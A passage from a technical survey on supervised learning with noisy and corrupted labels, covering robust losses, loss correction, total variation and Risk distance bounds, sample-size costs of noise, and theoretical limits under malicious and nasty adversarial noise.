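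If the flip rate σ(x) depends only on the input, and wrong labels are spread evenly over the other K − 1 classes, each input gets a weight of 1 − σ(x)K/(K − 1). As with covariate shift, the weights do harm only when the model class is too small to contain the best rule. Training then shifts mistakes towards the noisiest inputs. Ghosh and colleagues show that the resulting clean loss is at most the best clean loss divided by the smallest weight. With ten classes and flip rates up to 60%, that limit is three times the best clean loss.

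*Asymmetric Loss Functions for Learning with Noisy Labels* (2021) introduced a broader family of losses. A loss belongs to it if, whenever one label is more likely than every other, predicting that label minimises the expected loss. The noise need not be uniform, as long as the true label remains the most commonly recorded one at each input. Case M breaks that condition at a, and a developer can't check it from the records. Newer losses have similar limits. *rSDNet* (Jana and Ghosh, 2026) proves a label-noise guarantee for uniform noise. *Bounded Adjustment with Reliability-Guided Embedding for Imbalanced Learning with Noisy Labels* (Akhtar, Akarsh J. and colleagues, 2026) limits how much any one label can influence training, but states that this doesn't imply recovering the clean posterior. With synthetic label errors, its method had an average error across classes of 70.0%, compared with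 72.3% for the strongest rival.

### What happens when a network can memorise

Ghosh and colleagues trained networks on six data sets with corrupted labels and tested them on data with clean labels. The table shows the networks' percentage accuracy on handwritten digits (MNIST) and small photographs in ten classes (CIFAR-10).

| Data and loss | No noise | 30% uniform | 60% uniform | Class-conditional |
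|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, log loss | 99.4 | 91.4 | 58.9 | 57.8 |
| Digits, MAE | 99.2 | 98.9 | 98.0 | 97.1 |
| Photographs, log loss | 78.1 | 56.0 | 30.8 | 49.0 |
| Photographs, MAE | 78.1 | 70.1 | 53.3 | 61.4 |

MAE did far better than log loss, even with class-conditional noise. But its accuracy on the photographs still fell by 25 percentage points under uniform noise, although the theorem implies that such noise leaves the best model unchanged. One reason is that the sample is finite and 60% noise shrinks the differences in risk between models to a third of their original size. Ghosh and colleagues prove that the learned model still approaches the best one as the sample grows, but only for a class of models with limited flexibility. Their bound gives no guarantee for a network that can fit any labelling of its training set.

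The gradient of MAE probably explains its success here better than the theorem does. For a single photograph, MAE is lowest when the network gives a probability of 1 to the recorded label, even if that label is wrong, so a network that memorises every label has a training loss of zero. But the gradient with respect to the recorded class's logit has size 2u_y(1 − u_y) for MAE and 1 − u_y for log loss. When the network gives the recorded class a probability of only 1%, these sizes are 0.02 and 0.99. Under MAE, a wrong label on a photograph that the network already recognises therefore has little effect on training.

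MAE's small gradient on labels the network considers unlikely also slows learning from correct labels. With 100 classes, an untrained network gives each class about 1%, so at first MAE barely changes its weights. Ghosh and colleagues attribute MAE's slow training to this, and *Asymmetric Loss Functions for Learning with Noisy Labels* reports that symmetric losses usually underfit. Several later losses are compromises. Generalised cross-entropy lies between log loss and MAE, and the loss proposed in *Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks* lies between the unhinged loss and MAE.

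### Correction with the true noise table

Researchers usually blame the poor results of loss correction on badly estimated noise tables. Feng, Zhi and colleagues (2026), in *Deconstructing the Failure of Ideal Noise Correction*, tested this by giving forward correction the true table. They corrupted the labels in two sets of 50,000 training photographs, CIFAR-10 and the similar CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. They trained an 18-layer network for 800 passes through the data, far more than the usual 120. With correction, accuracy on clean test labels peaked early in training, then fell until it was no better than without correction.

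Their explanation compares two extremes. With unlimited data, the corrected network reports the true probabilities, while an uncorrected one reports the noisy ones. At the other extreme, every input appears once and the network fits each record separately. Forward correction then minimises

−log(Σ T(k, ỹ)·p_k), summed over the classes k,

where p_k is the predicted probability of class k and T(k, ỹ) is the chance that a true k appears as the recorded label ỹ. The sum is largest when all the probability goes to the class most likely to produce that record. Under uniform noise this is the recorded class itself, so the corrected network memorises the same labels as an uncorrected one, with complete confidence.

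Other kinds of noise can have stranger results. Feng and colleagues give this table for three classes:

| True class | Recorded as bird | Recorded as dog | Recorded as cat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bird | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| Dog | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.34 |

Each class keeps its own label more often than it gets any other, and the table is invertible, so the correction would be exact with unlimited data. But an example labeled "dog" is most likely a bird, and one labeled "cat" is most likely a dog. A network that fits each example separately will therefore classify examples labeled "dog" as birds and those labeled "cat" as dogs, and it will never predict "cat".

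Correction slows memorisation. Suppose a network trained with the case S table gives a patient a 0.9 probability of illness, but the patient is recorded as healthy. Log loss would pull the prediction towards 0, while forward correction pulls it towards 0.69, the probability of illness given both the prediction and the record. If training reached each target in turn, the next two would be 0.36 and 0.12. When many patients share an input, their other records stop this decline, but a photograph that appears only once has no other records to stop it.

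Feng and colleagues attribute the early peak to inputs where the noise changes the most likely label, because correction can improve the decision only there. Uniform noise never changes the most likely label, so this can't explain the peak under uniform noise. The gentler pull seems a better explanation there.

Two further experiments suggest that the theory holds when its conditions are met. In the first, Feng and colleagues trained only a linear classifier on top of a frozen, pretrained network, which leaves much less room for memorising. Correction then improved accuracy, especially at high noise rates, and made the reported probabilities much more reliable. In the second, they raised the number of noisy labels per photograph from one to ten, and the corrected network's accuracy rose steadily towards that of a network trained only on the correctly labelled examples.

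They then combined correction with pretraining and with Mixup, which trains on blends of two images and their labels. The table gives percentage accuracy on CIFAR-10 at four rates of uniform noise, and on Clothing1M, a set of a million pictures from shopping websites, about 38.5% of them mislabeled.

| Method | 20% | 50% | 80% | 90% | Clothing1M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log loss, no correction | 86.8 | 79.4 | 62.9 | 42.7 | 69.0 |
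| Forward correction | 86.8 | 79.8 | 63.3 | 42.9 | 69.8 |
| Mixup alone | 95.6 | 87.1 | 71.6 | 52.2 | 71.3 |
| Correction, Mixup and pretraining | 95.6 | 88.8 | 78.5 | 68.5 | 72.2 |
| The same, with the pretrained network frozen | 88.1 | 87.3 | 85.6 | 82.5 | 61.9 |
| DivideMix | 96.1 | 94.6 | 93.2 | 76.0 | 74.8 |

Correction alone added almost nothing. DivideMix, the best of the methods that pick out examples likely to have correct labels, beat Feng and colleagues' combinations everywhere in this table except at 90% noise, so they are generous in calling their combinations fully competitive with such methods. At 20% noise, Mixup alone did as well as the combination with an unfrozen network. The frozen network did best at 90% noise but worst on Clothing1M, perhaps because its fixed features suited those images poorly.

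The study shows that a perfect noise table isn't enough to prevent a collapse in accuracy, but it doesn't show that collapse is inevitable. A network that reproduced a random recorded label for every input would be about 20% accurate at 80% noise, and even the uncorrected network in the table scored 62.9%. A developer can also stop training near peak accuracy. Toner and Storkey's work implies that, under uniform noise, accuracy on held-out noisy labels is enough to find that peak.

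### Robust losses on labels from people

With robust losses, accuracy shows a similar rise and stall. Hu and Ma (2026), in *Robust Losses from Univariate Base Functions for Noisy-Label Learning*, trained networks with two such losses, generalised cross-entropy and a combination that includes an asymmetric loss. They used CIFAR-100 with synthetic noise and CIFAR-100N, the same photographs labelled by human annotators. Accuracy rose quickly at first in all five noise settings. In several, it later levelled off or fell, which Hu and Ma take as a sign that the networks were gradually fitting the wrong labels.

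They suspect that this overfitting spreads between classes. If some pictures of class 1 carry the label 3 and others the label 4, the network may learn a feature common to both groups, which would raise the probabilities of 3 and 4 together. Their loss has two parts. One raises the probability of the recorded class and lowers the rest, and the other compares the recorded class with every other class, one at a time. On human labels for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the two parts together gave higher accuracy than either alone. This supports the design, but it isn't direct evidence that overfitting spreads between classes.

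### Telling the failures apart

These failures have different causes, and they respond differently to more data and to better optimisation.

| Failure | More data of the same kind | Getting closer to the lowest training loss |
|---|---|---|
| Log loss with a linear model on the three points | No help | No help |
| MAE on case M records | No help | No help |
| MAE with many classes, early in training | Little help | Helps at first |
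| Forward correction with the true table | Helps | Makes it worse |

In the first two rows, the learner fails even with the whole distribution and a perfect optimiser. The theory predicts both failures, because the linear class is too small in one and the noise isn't uniform in the other. MAE trains slowly because it is hard to optimise, but a perfect optimiser wouldn't help a very flexible network, which reaches its lowest training loss by memorising the noisy labels. Forward correction collapses because the data are finite. The theorem about its minimiser is still true, but long training on 50,000 photographs with one label each doesn't find that minimiser.

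### When wrong labels help

Finite data can also make a little label noise useful. Lee and Barber (2021), in *Binary classification with corrupted labels*, point out that flipping a label with probability σ is the same as replacing it with a coin toss with probability 2σ. For a loss ℓ, the expected loss on the noisy labels is therefore

(1 − 2σ) · (clean risk + λR), with λ = 2σ/(1 − 2σ),

where R is the model's average loss on coin-toss labels. For a linear model with an ordinary convex loss, R grows roughly in proportion to the size of the weights, so the noise acts as a penalty on large weights. This matters most when a line separates the two classes perfectly in the sample. Log loss then has no minimum, because larger weights always lower it, and a few wrong labels stop the weights from growing.

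Lee and Barber prove that, for n examples with d features each, the excess risk is at most a constant times

√σ + √(d·log n / n) / √σ.

The first term is the bias from the noise, and the second is the error from the finite sample. The bound is lowest when σ is about √(d·log n / n), so the most useful amount of noise roughly halves when the sample quadruples. In simulations with 50 features and 400 examples, flipping a small share of the labels substantially reduced test risk. With 2,000 examples, it had no noticeable benefit.

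The results cover linear models with few features, and they measure loss on clean test data, using the same loss function as in training, rather than the error rate. They don't imply that noisy labels are better than clean ones, because a developer with clean labels could flip some at random or penalise large weights, while one with noisy labels can't choose the amount of noise.

The penalty also explains the three-point example, where keeping the weights small did harm because the linear model needed large ones. With a symmetric loss, R is the same for every model, so the noise adds no penalty. Uniform flips then don't change which model is best, and they can't regularise it either.

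## How much risk and how many extra examples does corruption cost?

If nobody corrects for corruption, the learned model may be worse than the best model trained on clean data, even with unlimited examples, and total variation distance limits how much worse. If the developer knows the kernel and corrects the loss, this gap disappears, but the learner needs more examples to reach the same accuracy.

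### What total variation distance guarantees

Let V be the total variation distance between P and P̃, and suppose the loss lies between 0 and 1. Then any model's risk under P differs from its risk under P̃ by at most V. We have already seen this for zero-one loss. It holds for other losses because a model's risk equals the probability that its loss exceeds a threshold, averaged over all thresholds from 0 to 1, and each of those probabilities differs by at most V between the two distributions.

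Write R for risk on P and R̃ for risk on P̃. Let h* be the best model on P and h̃ the best on P̃. Then

Bayes risk on P̃ ≤ R̃(h*) ≤ R(h*) + V = Bayes risk on P + V.

Exchanging P and P̃ gives the same limit in the other direction, so the Bayes risk moves by at most V. For the clean risk of the model learned on P̃,

R(h̃) ≤ R̃(h̃) + V ≤ R̃(h*) + V ≤ R(h*) + 2V.

The middle step holds because h̃ is the best model on P̃. The excess clean risk, meaning the clean risk above the best achievable, is therefore at most 2V. Neither argument depends on the model class.

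| | Case S | Case M |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation distance V | 0.14 | 0.275 |
| Change in Bayes risk | 0.14 | 0.125 |
| Excess clean risk of the learned rule | 0 | 0.40 |
| Limit on the excess, 2V | 0.28 | 0.55 |

In case S, where every label flips with probability 0.2, the Bayes risk changes by as much as the first bound allows. In case M, where half of the positives go missing, the excess clean risk is 0.40, below its limit of 0.55. A small change to case M brings it up to the limit. Suppose the register loses positives only among patients who tested positive, and loses just over 4/9 of those positives. V is then just over 0.45 × 4/9 = 0.2, and the learner switches to predicting 0 for everyone, with an excess of 0.40. This is about twice V, so the factor of two is unavoidable in general, and an adversary would aim for cases like this one.

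A developer can use these bounds without knowing the kernel, because V is at most the probability that corruption changes an example. If an audit shows that at most 3% of records are wrong, the Bayes risk changes by at most 0.03 and the learned model's excess clean risk is at most 0.06. In case S, 20% of the labels change but V is 0.14, because flips from 1 to 0 partly cancel flips from 0 to 1.

Both limits grow in proportion to the maximum loss. If missing a sick patient has a loss of 20 and a false alarm has a loss of 1, the same audit guarantees only that the excess is at most 1.2.

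### Comparing whole learning problems

Real data sets often have several defects at once, and the developer may also have changed the loss or the model class. In *Geometry and Stability of Supervised Learning Problems*, Mémoli, Vose and Williamson (2025) define a distance between learning problems that covers all of these changes. They describe a learning problem by its inputs, labels, distribution, loss and model class. Deficiency, by contrast, compares two experiments without fixing a loss or a model class.

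To compute their Risk distance between two problems, one first matches up the examples with a coupling. One then matches up the models so that every model in each class has at least one partner in the other. For each pair of partners h and h′, the gap is

average of |ℓ(h(x), y) − ℓ′(h′(x′), y′)| over the matched examples.

The Risk distance is the largest gap between any pair of partners, under the matching that makes this gap as small as possible. Mémoli and colleagues prove that the Bayes risks of two problems differ by at most this distance. They also prove that when only the distribution changes, the distance is at most V times the largest possible loss. The second bound follows from matching every model with itself and leaving as many examples as possible unchanged. The changed examples have total probability V, and each contributes at most the largest loss. In Case S, the Bayes risk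 moved by 0.14, so the distance is at least 0.14. It is also at most 0.14, because V is 0.14.

In one of their examples, a two-class problem, each label is replaced by a coin toss with probability ε. The Risk distance from the clean problem is then at most ε/2. Case S corresponds to ε = 0.4, so the bound is 0.2. This is looser than 0.14, but it holds for every clean distribution. ε can also vary with the input, in which case the bound is half its average. If a tenth of the photographs are blurry, annotators guess the labels for half of those, and all the other labels are right, the distance is at most 0.025.

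The Risk distance obeys the triangle inequality, so the bounds on successive changes can be added to bound their total effect. In the hospital example, a flood destroyed half of the old patients' files. Mémoli and colleagues bound the effect of this kind of selection bias by half the average of |1 − weight|. The weights were 4/3 for young patients and 2/3 for old ones, so the bound is 1/6. If a clerk then replaces 4% of the surviving labels with coin tosses, that adds at most 0.02. If the developer also modifies every model to predict illness throughout a region that contains 1% of the surviving patients, that adds at most 0.01. Together, the three changes move the Bayes risk by at most 0.197.

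However, a small Risk distance doesn't guarantee that the learned model is good. Suppose a clerk reverses every label in the two-input problem. If we match each rule with its opposite and each example with its reversed copy, all the losses agree, so the Risk distance is zero and the two problems are equally hard. But a rule learned from the reversed labels has a clean risk of 0.85. The bound on excess clean risk requires matching each model with itself, because the developer will deploy the same model that training produced.

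The Risk distance can also be far larger than the change in the best achievable risk. In another of their examples, there is a single input, the true label is always 0, the loss is squared error, and the model may predict any number. Corruption shifts half of the recorded labels by a small amount ε. The best achievable risk rises only from 0 to ε²/4, but the Risk distance is infinite however small ε is. This is because, for a model that predicts a large number b, an error of ε in the label changes the loss by about 2bε, and b has no limit. Mémoli and colleagues therefore also define a version that averages over models, so that models with extreme predictions can receive little weight.

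Nobody is likely to compute the Risk distance for a realistic problem. Even deciding whether it is zero is at least as hard as deciding whether two networks of points and links are the same apart from their labels. Mémoli and colleagues intend it as a tool for proving guarantees. They show that, under some conditions, the problem defined by a finite sample approaches the true one as the sample grows, but they leave open how fast. We need different tools to find how many extra examples corruption requires.

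### How many examples a corrected loss needs

Loss correction gives the right average for every model, but the individual losses become larger and more variable. In case S, the corrected zero-one loss is −1/3 when the prediction agrees with the record and 4/3 when it disagrees. More variable losses take more examples to average out.

Suppose the learner picks the model with the lowest corrected loss on n examples, from a class of N models. van Rooyen and Williamson prove that its expected excess clean risk is at most

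M · √(2 ln N / n),

where M is the largest absolute value of the corrected loss. For clean data M is 1. For labels that flip with probability σ, it is (1 − σ)/(1 − 2σ). The error falls as 1/√n in both cases, so to keep the same guarantee the learner needs M² times as many examples. That is 1.8 times as many at σ = 0.2 and 9 times as many at σ = 0.4.

These figures are too low, because M changes if we add a constant to the loss, which makes no difference to learning. Subtracting 1/2 from the clean zero-one loss turns 0 and 1 into −1/2 and 1/2, which halves M and so improves the guarantee for clean data. The corrected loss gains much less from the same trick. A fairer comparison uses the range, the gap between the largest and smallest loss. With range r, the bound becomes

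r · √(ln N / (2n)).

The loss has a range of 1 on clean data and the corrected loss has a range of 1/(1 − 2σ), so the bound requires 1/(1 − 2σ)² times as many examples when the data are corrupted. For a class of 1,000 models and an excess risk of at most 0.05, it requires about 1,400 clean examples, 3,800 corrupted examples at σ = 0.2, or 35,000 at σ = 0.4.

We can check how many extra examples noise requires in a task with a single input, whose label is 1 with probability 0.6. The learner predicts whichever label it sees more often. To pick the more likely label with 95% probability, it needs about 65 clean labels. If each label is flipped with probability σ = 0.2, the probability of recording a 1 drops to 0.56, and the learner needs about 185 labels, roughly 2.8 times as many. With σ = 0.4, the probability drops to 0.52, and the learner needs about 1,690, roughly 26 times as many as with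 clean labels. Noise multiplies the gap between this probability and one half by 1 − 2σ but leaves the random variation in the sample about the same, and halving the gap quadruples the number of examples needed to detect it.

### Whether a cleverer learner could pay less

An upper bound only shows that one method succeeds. Theorists use a minimax lower bound to show that no method does much better. It gives a level of excess risk that every learner must have, at least, on some clean distribution. The usual argument, due to Le Cam, takes two clean distributions that require different predictions. Noise makes samples from the two look more alike, and when they look nearly alike, any learner will often choose the wrong prediction for one of the distributions.

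For total variation distance, the contraction coefficient is the largest fraction of the distance between two distributions that can remain after the noise is applied. For label noise with flip rates ρ₁ and ρ₀ that sum to less than 1, the coefficient is 1 − ρ₀ − ρ₁, or 1 − 2σ when both rates equal σ. This value applies to the labels alone. Two distributions that also differ in their inputs keep more of their distance, because the noise leaves inputs unchanged, but Le Cam's method can use pairs with the same input distribution. Van Rooyen and Williamson show that if the method gives a lower bound of C/√n for clean data, it gives C/√((1 − 2σ)n) for noisy data.

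This coefficient isn't squared, so it implies only that the learner needs at least 1.7 times as many examples at σ = 0.2 and 5 times as many at σ = 0.4. Van Rooyen and Williamson noticed the gap between their bounds and wrote that they didn't know which bound was loose.

The lower bound was too weak for symmetric binary noise. *Transitions, Losses, and Re-parameterizations* (Kamalaruban, 2018) uses squared Hellinger distance, which sums (√p − √q)² over the possible outcomes, where p and q are the probabilities that the two distributions assign to each outcome. If one coin lands heads 60% of the time and another 40%, and each toss is misreported with probability 0.2, the coins are reported as heads 56% and 44% of the time.

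| Distance between the coins | Before noise | After noise | Fraction left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.2 | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Squared Hellinger | 0.0404 | 0.0145 | 0.36 |

Squared Hellinger distance is the better guide to sample size because, for two similar coins, it grows with the square of the difference between them, as does the evidence that each toss provides. Kamalaruban shows that for symmetric pairs like this one, the largest fraction that can survive is (1 − 2σ)². The lower bound uses such pairs when both kinds of mistake cost the same. The resulting excess risk is at least a constant times

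√(d / ((1 − 2σ)² n)),

where d is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that the model class can label in every possible way. The lower bound now scales in the same way as the upper bound based on the range.

| Bound | Coefficient used | Price | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper | Largest corrected loss | ((1 − σ)/(1 − 2σ))² | 1.8 | 9 |
| Upper | Range of corrected loss | 1/(1 − 2σ)² | 2.8 | 25 |
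| Lower | Total variation | 1/(1 − 2σ) | 1.7 | 5 |
| Lower | Squared Hellinger | 1/(1 − 2σ)² | 2.8 | 25 |

The unsquared coefficient does give the right multiplier for sample size when labels are missing at random. Suppose an annotator knows the answer for a random 60% of examples and tosses a coin for the rest. Half of the guesses are wrong, so the flip rate is 0.2 and the learner needs about 2.8 times as many examples as it would with clean labels. If the annotator left the doubtful examples blank, the learner could discard them and keep the 60% that are correctly labelled, so it would need 1/0.6, or about 1.7, times as many. In both cases 60% of the total variation distance survives, but with blanks the learner knows which examples to ignore.

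### Which labels to buy

van Rooyen and Williamson want their bounds to help people decide which data to pay for. Their upper bound suggests buying from the source with the lowest price per label times M², until the money or the supply runs out, and then from the next lowest. Their lower bound suggests buying from the source with the highest contraction coefficient per dollar. (When they compare the two rules, they drop the square on M, which makes the rules look more alike than they are.)

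Suppose a hospital has $12,000 to spend on labels from specialists, trainees or an online crowd, and each group makes symmetric errors at its own rate σ. Multiplying the number of labels from a group by (1 − 2σ)² gives the equivalent number of clean labels.

| Source | Flip rate | Price per label | Labels for $12,000 | Worth in clean labels | Score using 1 − 2σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialists | 0 | $10 | 1,200 | 1,200 | 1,200 |
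| Trainees | 0.2 | $3 | 4,000 | 1,440 | 2,400 |
| Crowd | 0.4 | $0.80 | 15,000 | 600 | 3,000 |

The trainees are the best choice. The rule based on the total variation coefficient would pick the crowd, which is the worst. The rule based on M² picks the trainees but ranks the crowd above the specialists. The last column shows what the labels would be worth if annotators left blanks instead of guessing. Asking the trainees to leave blanks would raise the worth of their labels from 1,440 to 2,400, provided they were unsure about a random set of patients. If they were unsure mainly about difficult patients, the remaining labels would cover those patients poorly.

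The ranking is sensitive to the error rates. If the trainees' flip rate were 23% instead of 20%, their labels would be worth slightly less than the specialists'. Checking 100 trainee labels would estimate the rate with a standard error of 4 percentage points, which isn't precise enough to distinguish 20% from 23%.

A learner can also combine clean and noisy labels. Van Rooyen and Williamson average the corrected losses of all examples with equal weight, and their bound replaces M² with the average of the sources' M² values. Equal weighting can waste good data. Suppose the hospital has already bought the 1,200 specialist labels, and someone donates the 15,000 crowd labels. Using the range in place of M gives the following.

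| Way of combining the labels | Worth in clean labels |
|---|---|
| Specialist labels only | 1,200 |
| All labels, corrected loss, equal weights | 698 |
| All labels, ordinary loss, equal weights | 1,089 |
| All labels, ordinary loss, crowd labels weighted by 0.2 | 1,800 |

The corrected loss multiplies the difference in loss between a right and a wrong prediction by 5 for each crowd label, so the least reliable source gets the most influence. The best weight on the ordinary loss is 1 − 2σ, which is 0.2 for the crowd and 1 for the specialists. With these weights, the values of the two sets add up, and free data can't make the guarantee worse.

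### Where the prices are inaccurate

The factor 1/(1 − 2σ)² is right for inputs whose label is close to a coin toss, but when the input determines the label, noise increases the number of examples needed by more. A learner with a single input needs one clean label, but at σ = 0.2 it needs seven noisy ones for a majority vote to be right with 95% probability, and at σ = 0.4 it needs about 65. Kamalaruban's formulas show the same pattern. When the clean label is certain, the fraction of squared Hellinger distance that survives the noise is 1 − √(1 − (1 − 2σ)²), which multiplies the number of examples needed by 5 at σ = 0.2 and by about 50 at σ = 0.4. Even so, Van Rooyen and Williamson prove that if the input determines the label and the class contains the best rule, the excess risk under label noise keeps falling as 1/n instead of the slower 1/√n, unless the flip rates add up to exactly 1.

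With asymmetric noise the bounds are further apart. In case M, the corrected loss of a recorded 1 differs by 3 between the two predictions, so the upper bound is 9 times as many examples as clean data would require. The total variation coefficient is 0.5, which gives a lower bound of 2 times as many. For an input where the clean probability of illness is close to one half, a direct calculation gives 3 times as many. The upper bound is higher because it uses the difference of 3 for every record, although three quarters of the records at such an input are 0s, whose corrected losses differ by only 1.

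All of these results on added risk and extra examples assume that the developer knows the corruption kernel, and that the kernel hasn't erased a distinction the best model depends on.

For neural networks, the upper bound is useless as an absolute guarantee. A network with a million 32-bit parameters has so many possible settings that, with 50,000 clean examples, the bound on its excess error rate is about 15, though no error rate can exceed 1. In their 2015 paper, van Rooyen and Williamson replace ln N with a measure of how far the learner's choice departs from a distribution over models fixed in advance. This extends the bound to infinite classes, but it gives a useful number only if training stays close to that distribution. The ratio between the noisy and clean bounds doesn't depend on N, and it may still be a reasonable guide when a network's training keeps it from memorising its examples.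 A network that memorises them doesn't average the noise away, so 2.8 times as many examples may not restore its accuracy.

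## How much more harm can an adversary do than random noise?

The increases in sample size above assume that the same known kernel corrupts every example. An adversary can choose how to corrupt examples, and sometimes which ones to corrupt. If 1% of labels flip at random, the best classifier stays the same, and a learner with enough data will find it. But an adversary who controls just 1% of the examples can force an error rate of 1% or 2%, however much data the learner has.

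### Three standard adversaries

The mildest model is Huber contamination, named after the statistician Peter Huber. The training data come from a mixture of the clean distribution and some other distribution Q:

P̃ = (1 − β)P + βQ.

The adversary chooses Q before anyone draws the sample. Q can also describe accidental corruption. *Robust Risk Minimization for Statistical Learning* (Osama, Zachariah and Stoica, 2019) uses it for outliers and systematic mislabeling, and says that 1% to 10% of the examples in routine data sets are usually corrupted.

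Leslie Valiant proposed malicious noise in 1985. In this model, an adversary gets the chance to replace each example with anything, independently with probability β. Kearns and Li (1993), in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, give this adversary unlimited computing power and knowledge of the clean distribution, the correct rule and the learner's internal state. The adversary can react to earlier examples but can't foresee later ones.

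In nasty noise, which Bshouty, Eiron and Kushilevitz introduced in 2002, the adversary sees the whole clean sample and picks which examples to replace. The number of replacements is random, with an average share of η. (Here η is a rate, not the posterior η(x) of earlier sections.)

| Model | Who picks the examples to corrupt | What the adversary knows about the sample |
|---|---|---|
| Huber contamination | Chance | Nothing |
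| Malicious noise | Chance | The examples so far |
| Nasty noise | The adversary | Every example |

*Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (Diochnos, 2026) draws a similar distinction between noise and poisoning. A poisoner can corrupt a limited number of examples and chooses which ones, while under noise, the examples that can be tampered with are determined by chance. By this test, nasty noise is closer to poisoning than to noise.

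Most of the theory assumes that a target function in the model class determines every label. The clean Bayes risk is then zero, so any error the learner makes is excess clean risk.

### Why some error is unavoidable

Kearns and Li proved their limit with what they call the method of induced distributions. The adversary makes two different clean problems produce identical training data, so the learner can't distinguish them.

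Suppose there are two inputs, u and v, and two possible targets. Both targets give u the label 1, but one gives v the label 1 and the other gives it 0. The input v has probability m. Whenever the malicious adversary gets a chance, they present v with the wrong label. The learner then sees v with the right label with probability (1 − β)m and with the wrong label with probability β. These are equal when

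m = β/(1 − β).

The data now look the same under both targets. Any rule must predict either 1 or 0 at v, so under one of the targets it will be wrong there, with an error rate of m. If β is larger than the adversary needs, they can pass some honest examples through unchanged to restore the balance. In the original proof, the learner had separate sources of positive and negative examples, and Diochnos reworked it for a single source.

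The nasty adversary does more damage at the same rate. They look through the clean sample and flip the label of each v with probability one half. Half of the v's then have each label, whichever target is true, and the adversary has changed a share m/2 of the sample. A rate of η therefore pays for

m = 2η.

At a noise rate of 1%, the two attacks give the learner the same data. Out of 10,000 examples, about 9,800 are u, 100 are v with label 1, and 100 are v with label 0. Under malicious noise, v had a clean probability of 1.01%, and the adversary added 100 mislabeled copies to 100 correctly labeled ones. Under nasty noise, v had a clean probability of 2%, and the adversary changed the labels on 100 of 200 correctly labeled copies. Each of these label changes removed a correct label as well as adding a wrong one, so the unavoidable error is about twice as large as under malicious noise.

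Random flips at 1% would leave about 99% of the labels at v correct. Diochnos also analyses an adversary who can choose whether to flip a label, but only on examples picked at random. This adversary can't concentrate the damage at v, because only about 1% of the examples there are picked. If the class contains the target, a learner that minimises its errors on the sample needs no more data than it would with random flips. To do lasting harm at a low rate, an adversary must either choose the examples or change the inputs.

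The limit on malicious noise also means that more accurate models require cleaner data. A learner can guarantee an error rate below ε only if the malicious noise rate is below ε/(1 + ε), which is 9.1% for an error rate of 10% and about 0.1% for an error rate of 0.1%. By contrast, for random label flips, Angluin and Laird (1987), in *Learning from Noisy Examples*, found an efficient algorithm that learns an important class of logical formulas at any flip rate below one half.

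A learner needs many more examples as the malicious rate approaches the limit. *Noise-tolerant Learning Near the Information-theoretic Bound* shows that if the rate is Δ below the limit, the learner needs on the order of ε/Δ² + d/Δ examples, where ε is the error and d is the VC dimension. For an error of 10%, reducing Δ from 0.01 to 0.001 raises the first term from 1,000 to 100,000.

### When random noise does as much damage

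Random noise is no longer easier to tolerate than an adversary's errors when the learner sees only positive examples, a setting Kearns and Li consider. Suppose there are 101 rare inputs, and each possible target labels exactly one of them negative. The other 100 appear equally often among the true positives. If errors add the negative input at the same frequency, all 101 look alike, and the learner can't tell which one is negative. An error rate of only 0.1% in the data is enough to keep the learner from guaranteeing an error below 10%.

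Even without an adversary, a source that sometimes mistakes a negative for a positive will produce exactly these errors if the excluded input is the only negative that occurs. Kearns and Li show that for many classes, a learner given both positive and negative examples can tolerate far more noise.

Ordinary noise can also be nearly as harmful as an adversary when its kernel is unfavourable. In the earlier medical example, 90% of patients who test positive are ill. The table shows what share of all training examples each kind of corruption must affect before a learner stops predicting that these patients are ill.

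| Corruption | Share of examples affected |
|---|---|
| Nasty noise | 20% |
| Missing positives at random, as in case M | 24% |
| Malicious noise | 29% |
| Symmetric random flips | 50% |

Under the first three, the learned rule's clean risk jumps from 0.15 to 0.55 at that point. Missing positives need a smaller share than malicious noise because every error removes a correct positive and adds a false negative. The malicious adversary can only corrupt randomly selected examples, many of which were not positives after a positive test.

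### What tossing a coin achieves

The limits above apply to rules that always give the same answer for the same input. A learner that tosses a fair coin to predict at v is wrong there half the time under either target, which halves its worst-case error. *Robust Learning with Optimal Error* (Blanc, 2026) works out how much random predictions can help in general. The table gives the lowest error rate a learner can guarantee for any target, with unlimited data and a corruption rate of 1%.

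| Who picks the examples | What may change | Fixed answers | Randomised answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | Labels | 0 | 0 |
| Chance | Inputs and labels | 1.01% | 0.51% |
| The adversary | Labels | 2% | 1% |
| The adversary | Inputs and labels | 2% | 1.5% |

The last figure falls to 1% if the learner knows the clean distribution of inputs, because it can then detect when some inputs have become too common or too rare. The learner can estimate this distribution from clean unlabeled examples, which are often easy to get.

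For malicious noise, Blanc's algorithm keeps a weighted mixture of models. In each round, it finds the model in the class that, if it were the true target, would make the current predictions look worst on the data. It adds some of that model to the mixture and repeats until no possible target makes the predictions look bad. It then chooses each prediction at random, with probabilities that depend on how strongly the mixture favours each label.

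The coin tosses matter most when one input appears many times, as v does. If no single input is common, a learner can toss a coin for each input in advance, fix the answers, and have about the same error. Most sets of photographs probably meet this condition. Fixing the answers in advance doesn't help a developer whose data contain a few very common inputs.

### What ordinary training achieves

If we consider only fixed answers, the best method is surprisingly simple. Empirical risk minimisation, which picks the model with the fewest errors on the training sample, reaches the best possible error for all of these adversaries, as Blanc notes. For Huber contamination the reason takes one line. Let R be clean risk, R_Q risk on Q, h* the best clean model, and h̃ the model with the lowest risk on the mixture. Then

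(1 − β)R(h̃) + βR_Q(h̃) ≤ (1 − β)R(h*) + βR_Q(h*).

Since R_Q lies between 0 and 1, R(h̃) exceeds R(h*) by at most β/(1 − β), even if the clean Bayes risk isn't zero. For nasty noise, the total variation bound from the previous section limits the excess to 2η.

Kearns and Li prove a version for finite samples. Suppose we want a clean error below 4% and the malicious rate is below 1%. A model with a clean error of 4% or more disagrees with at least 3% of the training examples on average, while the true target disagrees with fewer than 1% on average. With enough examples, any model that disagrees with at most 2% of them therefore has a clean error below 4%. The number of examples needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of models.

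These guarantees depend on a bounded loss. With squared error, one bad example can have as much influence as thousands of good ones. Osama and colleagues illustrate this with a regression line and a cluster of corrupted points. Once the cluster is far enough away, the line with the lowest average loss fits the clean data badly.

### Trimming and robust risk minimisation

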